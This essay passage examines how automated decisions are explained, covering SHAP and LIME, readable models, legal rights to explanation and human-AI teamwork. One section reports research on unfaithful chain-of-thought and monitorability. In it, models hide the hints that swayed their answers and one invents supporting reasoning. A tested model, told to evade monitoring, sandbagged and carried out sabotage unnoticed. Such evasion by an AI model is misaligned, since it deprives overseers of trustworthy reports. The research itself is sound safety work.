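|---|---|---|
| Income of $1,400 | 20% | 30% |
| Income of $2,400 | 60% | 80% |

SHAP starts from a typical applicant's file and switches the facts to the applicant's own, one at a time. If income goes first, the estimate rises from 20% to 60%, and then to 80% with the missing payslips, so income gets 40 points and payslips get 20. If payslips go first, the estimate rises from 20% to 30% and then to 80%, so payslips get 10 points and income gets 50. SHAP averages over every possible order, which gives income 45 points and payslips 15. These add up to the 60-point difference between the typical applicant and this one. With 20 facts there are more than two quintillion orders, so programs use shortcuts or samples.

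LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Suppose the model treats all incomes above $2,000 alike, and each missing payslip adds 10 points at this income level. If the copies have incomes between $2,300 and $2,500, changing the income makes no difference, so LIME will give income a weight of zero and attribute everything to the payslips.

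A letter based on SHAP would give the applicant's income as the main reason for the refusal, while one based on LIME would give the missing payslips. Both describe the model correctly, because SHAP compares him with a typical applicant and LIME measures the effect of small changes to his own file. But the LIME letter could mislead him, because if he sent in both payslips, his estimate would fall only to 60% and the machine would refuse him again.

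Real explanations disagree in the same way. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen them conflict. One described a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it in the applicant's favour. The team also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of their answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that, in credit data, the methods LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important facts overall, but the fact LIME ranked first came eleventh in SHAP.

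The way an office records its data can also change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) left a model unchanged but gave it a representative value for each person's age band instead of the exact age. The contribution SHAP attributed to age changed greatly while the model's decision stayed the same in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the bands. Some change was to be expected because the model received a different number, but an applicant would find it strange to get a new reason because the office had rounded his age.

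Changing the model can have a similar effect. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of the three most important facts. Sex might be in the top three for one model and not for the other, so an auditor checking for discrimination would flag only one of them. Both explanations came from the same method and were mathematically correct. Each explanation is therefore evidence about one model, and an office that changes supplier may have to give applicants new reasons for the same refusals.

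The methods sometimes agree. On German loan data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that three methods gave consistent results for the loan's length, its size and the lack of a checking account, but only partly agreed about age. A tester could reasonably put more trust in the results for the first three factors. But the methods could agree and still be wrong, because they all work by changing or comparing inputs and may miss the same things.

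### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use models people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An after-the-fact explanation must be wrong about some cases, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. Nobody can easily tell which cases are wrong. A points table or a short list of rules avoids this problem because people can follow the calculation itself.

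Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate when the data is a table of meaningful facts, such as age, income and past convictions. Many different models usually fit the same data with nearly equal accuracy, and she expected at least one of them to be simple. In her best-known example, three rules using only age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. That standard is easy to meet, though, since COMPAS does no better than untrained online workers.

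The evidence is mixed on whether opaque models are more accurate than readable ones. In the New York bail study, a standard formula achieved about four-fifths of the machine-learning model's gain over the judges, so the opaque model had a real but modest advantage. Krishna and colleagues say that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler ones. No general rule can settle the matter for a particular office, but the office can build both kinds of model from its own files and compare them on cases not used to build either. If the opaque model wrongly refuses 420 eligible people a year and the best readable one wrongly refuses 430, the office has to decide whether a rule that everyone can check is worth ten more wrongful refusals a year. The choice would be much harder if the readable model wrongly refused 550.

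Readable models cannot compete in the same way on images and free text. A single pixel in a scan has no meaning by itself, so a rule about thousands of pixels would be unreadable. After-the-fact methods also work poorly on this kind of data. In one of the tests by Krishna and colleagues, two methods that ranked the importance of each pixel in a picture produced practically unrelated rankings, with a correlation of 0.001. Two other methods, which worked on larger patches of each picture, agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed the same word at the same rank less than 10% of the time.

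An office that receives both forms and letters could limit the opaque part of its process to reading the letters. A language model might extract the income and rent from a letter, and a published rule could then determine the outcome. An officer or the applicant could check the extracted figures against the letter without knowing how the model found them.

As Robodebt showed, a rule can be easy to follow and still be wrong. Krishna and colleagues cite research in which supposedly readable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes, so people may even become less careful with a readable model.

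### Testing a language model's reasons

Many recent language models, known as reasoning models, write a long "chain of thought" before giving the user a shorter answer. Researchers call the chain of thought faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the answer. Nobody has a full record of the real influences, so researchers introduce an influence themselves, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) explains. They add a cue to the question, check whether it changes the answer, and look for any mention of it in the chain of thought.

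The cue might be a line saying that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model chooses A without the line and C with it, the line changed the answer. An explanation that argues for C purely from chemistry leaves out that cause, much as the shoppers' explanations did when they praised the stockings.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two models with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an improperly obtained answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The workings that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long working is not evidence that the model has disclosed the hint. Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more and mentioned them less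 than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. The share of workings that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of training predicted this share better than model size did. The exact figures are uncertain because language models did much of the marking, and different marking methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same workings.

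An invented example shows why it matters how often a model's working mentions an improper influence. Suppose the tone of an applicant's letter sways 200 of a model's 1,000 refusals. If the working mentions this 25% of the time, 50 refusals will mention tone and 950 will not, but tone will still have swayed 150 of those 950, or 16%. An inspector who finds no mention of tone can therefore lower the estimated chance that it swayed the refusal only from 20% to 16%. If the working mentions it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. A mention of an improper influence is strong evidence, but the absence of one is weak evidence unless someone has measured how often that model omits such influences on cases like the office's own. The hiring tests described earlier, in which workings never mentioned the race or gender that changed a decision, suggest that such omissions can be common.

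Applicants would usually see only the final answer, which may reveal less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), by the same researcher, searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model's wrong answer matched it. Such words appeared in the working but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose workings disclosed the most in the first study, left the hint out of the answer after mentioning it in the working 92.5% of the time. Searching for words is a crude method, since "source" or "pattern" can turn up by chance, and some of the answers may have been mistakes the model would have made without the hint. Even so, an office that keeps only the refusal letter would discard the working, which is the more useful record.

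In another test, researchers insert a mistake into the working or cut it short, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model did not depend on that part of the working. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews such tests and reports that models depend more on their working when a problem takes a lot of computation and when they were trained for reasoning. Large models without that training often don't use what they write to reach their answers. This suggests that the working is least reliable for easy decisions, which are the ones an office would most want to automate.

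### Written reasoning and model internals in 2026

A model's written reasoning can still help someone watching for misconduct, even if it omits some influences. Researchers call how well a reader can detect what the model is doing from this reasoning "monitorability". Monitorability was lower in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that the new model can control its written reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

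OpenAI also reports that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, the results show that written reasoning is not getting steadily more dependable as models improve, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading it. Most of the evasion came from tests that asked for it, which a benefits office would not do, so the results do not show that Astra would conceal why it refused an applicant.

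A design change could make this worse. Astra uses "looped" layers, which repeat part of the calculation before the model writes the next piece of text, so the model can do more of its work in numbers instead of words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

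The alternative is to examine the numbers inside the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* recounts how Anthropic's researchers traced parts of the calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which the model had invented plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The fabrication was visible in the traced calculation but not in the text. Young describes other researchers who read a model's internal state partway through its reasoning and found that it had often settled on an answer early, then kept writing as if still working it out. Researchers can also use this kind of access to correct a fault, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring study when they reduced bias by adjusting a model's internal numbers.

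These methods can detect false explanations that reading the text cannot. But finding a pattern linked to race or to a planted answer is much easier than fully explaining why a model refused one applicant.

### Finding errors, contesting a decision, reassurance

An unreliable explanation can still help find errors if someone checks it. If SHAP indicates that irregular work histories raise the estimate in thousands of refusals, specialists can recheck a sample of those files. If a language model's stated reasoning includes an income that isn't in the file, an officer can correct the error. Following a false lead wastes some time, but it would be a more serious mistake to stop checking because the explanations seem reasonable.

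Contesting one decision requires more than evidence that the model is sometimes wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe a rejected borrower who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. That seems absurd, and it suggests that the model is wrong about some applicants similar to her. It doesn't show that the model is wrong about her, so the bank can admit the oddity and still reject her.

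They identify three kinds of evidence that should change the decision by the bank's own standards. The first is that the file contains a wrong fact, and correcting it changes the result. The second is that the bank ignored a fact that would have overridden the rest, such as a guarantee from a wealthy relative. The third is that other models, equally accurate and equally well justified, would have approved her. The third is harder to apply because equally good models often give different results in borderline cases, and reversing every such refusal would amount to lowering the threshold.

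None of the three requires an account of how the model works. To use the first two, a refused applicant needs to see the facts that the machine used and have a way to correct them. If the rule is readable, he can also redo the calculation. An officer's stated reason can help him even if it wasn't her real one. If she writes that his income was $2,400 and he proves that it was $1,400, she has to find another ground or reverse the refusal. A language model's letter can work the same way if the office treats the stated reason as binding and doesn't just ask the model for a new one.

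An explanation that nobody can check or act on offers only reassurance, and people are easily reassured. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing an explanation was available made people feel they understood an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation, and could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. To test whether its own staff do the same, an office could borrow the trick with the photographs, attaching some explanations to the wrong decisions in a set of practice files and counting how many the reviewers notice.

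## Deciding whether the person affected is owed an explanation

Suppose the invented benefits office has tested its machine and found that it wrongly refuses fewer people than the officers do. A refused applicant asks why. The office can tell her how often the machine is right, but it cannot reliably explain how the machine reached her result. An officer's explanation might be no more reliable, since people often misreport their own reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether the office still owes her an explanation.

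### The charge of a double standard

The best-known case against asking more of machines than of people comes from Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument like this:

1. Opaque machines are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to demand that opaque machines be more transparent.
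3. It is therefore a mistake to demand it.

The experiments in which people sincerely gave false reasons support the first premise. The second premise rests on the fact that applicants already accept an officer's decisions even though nobody can inspect her mind. A machine that discloses as much as she does should therefore be acceptable too.

Zerilli and colleagues want machines to explain their decisions in everyday terms. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. A chess program's next move is much easier to predict by assuming the program wants to win than by studying its circuits. Officials usually explain themselves in the same terms. A judge might say she gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was remorseful. *AI, Opacity, and Personal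 Autonomy* (2022) notes that hiring committees write that a candidate's references are unconvincing, and never describe what happened in the members' brains.

Zerilli adds in a later paper, *Explaining machine learning decisions*, that such an explanation must also track the system's behaviour. According to Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Zerilli would require it to predict the machine's decisions at least as well as people's stated reasons predict theirs. The invented office could test this by taking 100 refusals whose letters give the applicant's income as the reason, lowering the income in each file to below the limit, and running the files again. The machine's stated reasons would be a useful guide if it now approved 90 of them, but not if it approved 40. The office would also need to measure how well its officers' stated reasons predict their decisions. Peters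 knew of no study that had compared machines with people in this way, so the claim that machines already match people is a guess until someone does.

The second premise has a different weakness because societies have safeguards against the opacity of officials. A judge has to hear both sides and give reasons in public, and the ruling can be appealed. Peters cites the philosopher Maclure, who thinks such institutions can make up for the limits of individual minds. Treating the machine and the officer equally would mean applying the same safeguards to the machine's decisions. The double-standard argument is therefore a good answer to a demand to see the machine's inner workings, but a poor one to an applicant who only wants what an officer would have had to give her.

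A single standard for human and machine decisions could also be a high one. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) argues that a right to explanation should depend on whether a decision seriously affects someone's life over the long term, and much less on whether an algorithm made it. On that view, a family that loses its benefits has the same claim to an explanation whether a person or an algorithm made the decision.

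### Failures that no person would make

Hill disputes only the second premise. He says human minds are opaque, but their hidden processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so people know roughly what to expect. AI systems change quickly and differ from one another, and their hidden processes could produce results that no person would. His extreme example, from writers who fear that AI could destroy humanity, is a system that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. His more ordinary example is discrimination. Human racism is fairly predictable, but a machine may discriminate and conceal it in new ways.

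Hill overstates how uniform people are. The judges in the 1981 sentencing study, for example, often disagreed widely about the same case. His point is stronger as a claim about the range of possible mistakes. A tired officer may refuse a good application, but she is unlikely to refuse everyone whose postcode ends in 7. The paper-clip example has little relevance to a machine that can only grant or refuse applications, though it would matter more for one with a wider mandate.

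Even so, Hill's argument is mainly a good reason for the office to test its machine more thoroughly than its officers. It gives the office much less reason to think that it owes this applicant an explanation, because the office has to compare many cases to find an unfamiliar prejudice, and a letter to one applicant won't reveal it.

Another reason some people would demand more of machines is that everyday explanations are useless when something breaks. Suppose a software update makes the benefits machine read annual incomes as monthly ones. The explanation "It believed her income was too high" is true in Dennett's sense, but it does not identify the fault. Likewise, when a driverless car brakes for no visible reason, investigators need to know which sensor or piece of code failed.

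The same thing happens with people. If an officer misreads figures because her eyesight is failing, her beliefs about the figures explain the refusals, but her manager needs to know about her eyes. In both cases, it seems reasonable to look beneath the stated reasons when they can't account for the error. This is more urgent with a machine, because it will repeat the fault on every similar file. But the engineers need to know about the update, while the applicant needs to see the income figure that the machine used.

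### Reasons as commitments

Peters argues that someone who gives a reason for a decision usually also commits herself to acting on that reason later. Suppose a recruiter rejects one candidate for lack of experience and then hires another who has even less. Her colleagues will object, and to avoid such objections she will try to apply the standard she announced. So even if lack of experience wasn't why she rejected the first candidate, it can become a real reason for her later decisions.

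Follow-ups to the experiment with swapped photographs support this. People who had explained a choice they never made tended to make that choice when they saw the two faces again. In another study, Strandberg and colleagues falsely told people that they had taken the opposite side on a political question. Many didn't notice and defended the position. Their views were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

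Explanation programs such as LIME don't change how a model makes its decisions. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that attributes the predictions to age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. A person who had given age as the reason would feel some pressure to start using it, but the system will keep using ethnicity, and the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices.

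Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines, and his evidence supports little more than that. Complaints about inconsistency are rare, so he infers that people generally keep to their stated reasons. But applicants hardly ever see one another's files, and the insurance executives described earlier had no idea how widely their underwriters disagreed. Keeping to a stated reason can also make matters worse. An officer who refused a man because of his spelling, but blamed thin evidence of a job search, may start demanding more evidence from everyone, which does nothing for the man she has already refused.

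An office can also make the commitment itself by keeping a record of the reasons in its letters and reversing any refusal that contradicts them. If it uses a language model, it could give the model earlier decisions on similar files and test whether the model follows them. Peters sets aside such combinations of people and machines, so his argument applies to a machine working by itself. But he warns that people trust a reason partly because they assume that whoever gave it will stand by it, so their trust in an automated letter is misplaced unless somebody at the office will honour what it says.

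### Being properly considered

An applicant might accept that the refusal was correct and still complain that nobody considered her. The philosophers Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that decision-makers owe due consideration to the people they decide about. An office that doesn't know which facts its machine used can hardly assure her that the decision took her rent into account and ignored her accent.

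The office could reply that it tested the machine on thousands of files before using it, which may be more care than an officer with 12 minutes can give to one. But that care went into a general policy rather than the applicant's file. Tests on her own file would be more convincing. If changing her surname doesn't affect the decision and correcting her rent does, the office has some evidence that the machine responded to the right things in her case. These tests cover only the changes someone thought to try, and they will seem irrelevant to anyone who believes that consideration has to come from a person.

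### Proof without explanation in medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades on good evidence that it relieved pain, before anyone knew how. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) uses the history of medicine to argue that proof can matter more than explanation. Critics want a medical AI system to show how its advice follows from the causes of disease and the principles of treatment. London replies that medicine often can't do this for its own treatments, because knowledge of the body is incomplete. When theories are that uncertain, it is safer to rely on tests of whether something works.

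Insisting on explanations may also favour the less accurate decision-maker. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London says that health professionals routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods. Some writers have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice".

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret, and that designers should take this into account. Doing so could save lives. In an invented example, doctors find 70 of every 100 cancers unaided, 85 by following an interpretable system and 90 by following an opaque one. If they always follow the interpretable system but follow the opaque one only half the time, they find 85 cancers with the first and 80 with the second. The argument is sensible for tools that advise doctors, but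 it fails when the machine decides alone, because the opaque system then finds 90 cancers whether or not doctors trust it.

The same limit applies to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, which argues that even approximate explanations are useful. They can help doctors understand a system, improve the combined accuracy of doctor and machine, and justify what they do. All of these benefits require a doctor to be involved.

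London's comparison works best where the patient and the hospital want the same thing. A patient can refuse a pill, or stop taking it if it makes him ill, but an applicant can't opt out of a rejection, and the office that rejects him may have a budget to protect. Machine Learning for Science (2022) calls such situations adversarial and says that an explanation should then help the recipient act, for example by objecting or doing better next time. Some medical decisions are adversarial too. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied decided which patients got extra help, and proof that it predicted costs accurately would not have answered the complaint of a sick patient who was left out.

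### Showing that a decision is right

Some philosophers think demands for transparency focus on how a machine reached a decision, when people mostly need to know why the decision is correct. Suppose a machine refuses an application because of a combination of postcode, rent and job title that reliably indicates an income over the limit. An accurate account of that combination would confuse the applicant. If the office instead told her that her income was $2,400 and the limit was $1,800, she would know whether the refusal was right, even though the machine never compared those two numbers.

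This proposal clearly helps someone who wants to contest a result. She can dispute the $2,400, and if the figure is correct and the rule is lawful, she has no grounds to complain about eligibility. But a machine might produce a respectable justification for whatever it had already decided. A lender's system could reject applicants from one group on the grounds that a credit score of 680 is too low, while accepting applicants from another group at 660. Each rejection letter would look reasonable, and supporters of the proposal accept that someone would have to compare many letters to find the problem.

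They also tend to assume that a professional reads the justification and can reject the machine's advice if the reasoning is bad. When the machine decides alone, a bad justification goes straight to the applicant, who may be least able to spot the flaw.

If the income limit is enough to show that a refusal was right, the office could use the limit to decide and wouldn't need an opaque machine. The proposal is most useful where a justification is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a machine might find, in 200 pages of bank records, a regular payment that the applicant hadn't declared, and anyone could then check the page. The proposal is least useful for a judgement such as whether someone made reasonable efforts to find work, because the justification is as hard to check as the decision.

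Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, propose explaining the system as a product designed for a purpose. Its owner would publish the system's purpose, how well it serves that purpose and the evidence for this. The benefits office would include how much weight it gives to wrongful refusals and to wrongful grants. The public could then judge the policy, but the applicant would learn only how people like her generally fare.

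### Planning ahead and contesting a result

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need to plan around the decisions of institutions that control important parts of their lives, and to contest those institutions' mistakes.

People may need different explanations to plan ahead and to contest a decision. A hotel cleaner who is offered two weeks' extra work needs to know, before she accepts, whether it will cost her a month's benefits, and the answer must still hold when the office decides. A published rule would give her that answer. An explanation of last year's refusal might not, particularly if the office has since rebuilt the model. To contest a refusal, she needs to know which facts the machine was given and which of them made the difference.

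Neither need depends on whether the decider is a person or a machine. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that an inscrutable official threatens autonomy, people's ability to run their own lives, just as an inscrutable program does. Someone who demands explanations for this reason can demand them from officials and machines alike, without applying a double standard.

A right to an explanation is of little use if nobody can satisfy it, and Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. Her objection is serious for anyone who wants the true and complete reason for a refusal, but an applicant may be able to contest the refusal without knowing that reason.

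*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes giving people a right to test the evidence. It bases this on differences between machines and people. A machine makes the same decision in thousands of cases, which leaves patterns that anyone with access can check. Lawyers can't cross-examine an algorithm as they can an official, so testing is the only way to probe its decision. A machine's scores also allow exact comparisons. If an applicant scored 0.73 and needed 0.80, her representative could correct a wrong salary figure from her employer, run the file again and see whether she passes. A human officer can't reliably say what they would have decided if the file had been different.

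The owner wouldn't have to reveal the system's internal workings. In high-risk fields, licensed representatives would run the tests on people's behalf, which would also make it harder for applicants to search for wording that fools the system.

If the applicant's representative finds that a different surname would have changed the result, the applicant has a strong ground for appeal. It is less useful to find that an income $500 lower would have changed it, since her income may really have been too high. Loi and colleagues warn that such statements simplify how a model works and can mislead people about the values built into it. A letter saying that $500 less would have been enough might lead her to think that the office cares only about income, when missing payslips had counted almost as much.

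### What the public says it wants

An office can learn from surveys and interviews what people would accept. Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people thought it most important to understand an AI system when the stakes were high and resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between understanding and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same conditions.

In research for the British government, BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* found that trust in an algorithm depended more on where an organisation used it than on what participants already knew or thought about technology. Participants considered how likely and how severe a bad outcome would be. They had little personal interest in reading about the algorithms, yet thought that every category of information should be available to citizens and experts. People can likewise value a right of appeal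 that they never expect to use, partly because others will use it.

These attitudes don't settle what an office owes to a person it has refused. Most respondents will never be among the few people an accurate machine gets wrong. People's preference for human deciders may also depend on the illusion that they understand how humans decide. The psychologists who measured that illusion warned that stricter transparency standards for algorithms that are inscrutable yet more accurate than people could harm social welfare. The British Psychological Society digest's writer answered that "yet more accurate" was an important qualifier, and that each field would need clear evidence of the greater accuracy.

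### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) discussed what this could mean for machine learning, which finds correlations that predict well without showing why they hold. Lawyers then argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to have a particular decision explained.

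Smith (2025) notes in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* that recent case law has affirmed the right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

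Given the words "actually applied", the court would probably not accept a justification that the machine's owner wrote afterwards and that had no connection to how the system used the customer's data, even if it showed that the refusal was correct. But the court did not require anyone to trace the model's internal calculations. Its suggestion about different data is close to the tests that *Beyond Explanation* recommends.

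The GDPR's protection against automated decisions includes a right to human intervention, but Smith points out that the protection covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. The Act's provisions take effect on different dates, so an organisation has to check when Article 86 applies to it.

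Smith doubts that explaining individual decisions will achieve much by itself. Many people don't know they have these rights. A refused applicant may get a formally adequate explanation and learn nothing about where the data came from or what commercial interests shaped the system. If several organisations built and ran the system, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Michigan's fraud system and Robodebt support her concern, because explaining individual decisions would not have been enough to expose the bad rules behind them.

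### When proof is enough and when it is not

Proof that a machine is reliable is enough, without an explanation, when the person and the institution want the same result and later events will reveal mistakes. Suppose a machine in an emergency department orders a test for a blocked heart artery. The patient wants to know whether he has one, and he can decline the test. If the hospital has shown that the machine finds more blocked arteries than its doctors do, without doing worse for some groups of patients, it doesn't owe him an explanation of how the machine chose him. Failing to order a test is harder to justify this way, because the patient may never know that a test was an option. The hospital would also have to follow up untested patients to find out whether the machine had missed any blockages.

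An applicant who is refused benefits needs an explanation as well as proof that the machine is accurate, because the office's interests may conflict with hers and she can supply facts that it lacks. She should be able to see the information the machine used, learn which rule or standard she failed to meet, correct any errors and get a new decision. If a machine's refusals can't meet these conditions, it should not refuse anyone by itself, although it could still grant applications. She doesn't need to know how the machine combined the facts unless that is the only way to find out whether it used something improper, and the office can often test for that directly.

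An institution is entitled to make some decisions partly because it gives reasons for them. A court that jails a defendant before trial takes away the liberty of someone it has not convicted. A risk score alone gives the defendant little to dispute. If a judge says that he is likely to flee, a higher court can decide whether that claim justifies jail. The judge may be mistaken about what moved her, but the reason she gave publicly must justify the court's decision regardless.

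Requiring a judge's reasons means that some defendants will stay in jail whom a better forecast would have freed. The New York simulation suggested that a model could jail fewer people without more missed court dates. The court could avoid some of these detentions by letting the model release people without a hearing, since a defendant who is going home has little need to contest the decision.

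## Choosing between a person, a machine and the two together

Many institutions avoid choosing between a person and a machine by having the machine advise and a person decide. They hope the machine will supply consistency and the person will catch its mistakes. For this to work, the person has to recognise the machine's wrong answers and leave the right ones alone. Otherwise, the decisions may be worse than the machine's alone.

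### How well people and machines do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI systems performed alone and together. Across 370 comparisons, people working with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. A supplier can therefore truthfully claim that its system improves people's decisions even if the system would do better without them.

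The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, combining them with the AI improved on their results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54 standard deviations. One study ran the same experiment on different tasks, with similar participants and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
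|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Participants who could recognise birds could often tell when the AI had misidentified one, but those judging hotel reviews had little basis for overruling it. This is a problem for human review as a safeguard, because the case for automating a decision usually starts with evidence that the machine is better than people.

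The losses came from tasks with a fixed set of options, such as granting or refusing an application. In creative tasks such as writing, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could have been due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided a task in advance, with people doing one part and the AI another, which is too few to show whether that works better.

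In an earlier review by Hemmer and colleagues in 2021, people using an algorithm also did best in only 16 of 53 articles. But these averages cover very different experiments, many of them with students or online workers, and the AI systems are several years old. Comparing a combination with the better of its two members also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because when the two members perform about equally well, the higher score is partly due to luck. An office can't use the average to predict its own results, but it shouldn't assume that adding a reviewer will help.

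### Judges who overrule a risk score

Experienced officials working on real cases might do better than participants in an experiment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and often overrode it. To separate skill from strictness, the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the study compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

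The team estimated the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from the records of more lenient judges. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

These more accurate judges resembled the others in politics and experience and were no more lenient, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the recorded facts similarly. The difference in accuracy seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted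 to dramatic cases. After hearing that a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to jail other people whose risk was low. Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence about the judges' reasoning as suggestive.

The Wisconsin trial found no clear advantage in relying on the score alone, but it tested a different score and did not compare the judge and the score at the same level of strictness. If the results from the mid-Atlantic city apply elsewhere, the right to override should depend on who holds it. The invented benefits office could have specialists recheck a sample of each officer's overrides and let only officers with good records continue. To do this fairly, it would need many overrides from each officer, because an officer with an even chance of being right each time would get at least 12 out of 20 right about a quarter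 of the time.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even experts may not use good advice well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied the information that professional radiologists received. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information that the AI lacked, such as a patient's history, did. Agarwal and colleagues reported the same main results in an August 2026 version.

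The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they themselves knew. Suppose a radiologist's judgment and the AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow on an X-ray. The AI's agreement feels like a second opinion, but it relies on the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless people can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

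*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether a person and a machine judge independently. In its example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. Taken by itself, a flag from either means a 6.5% chance of disease. When both flag a patient, the chance rises to 83.1% if they use different evidence, but stays at 6.5% if they use exactly the same evidence and always agree.

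Their model extends this idea to estimates of a quantity, such as an applicant's monthly income. It measures information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the average squared error of an estimate based on that information alone. The precisions of independent pieces of information add up. The overlap is the share of the machine's information that the person already has.

Suppose the general information available before anyone opens the file has a precision of 1, the person's information about the case 2, and the machine's 3. The overlap is 0.6.

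| Who makes the estimate | Calculation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1 / (1 + 2) | 0.333 |
| Machine alone | 1 / (1 + 3) | 0.250 |
| Person who uses the machine's advice ideally | 1 / (1 + 2 + 1.04) | 0.247 |
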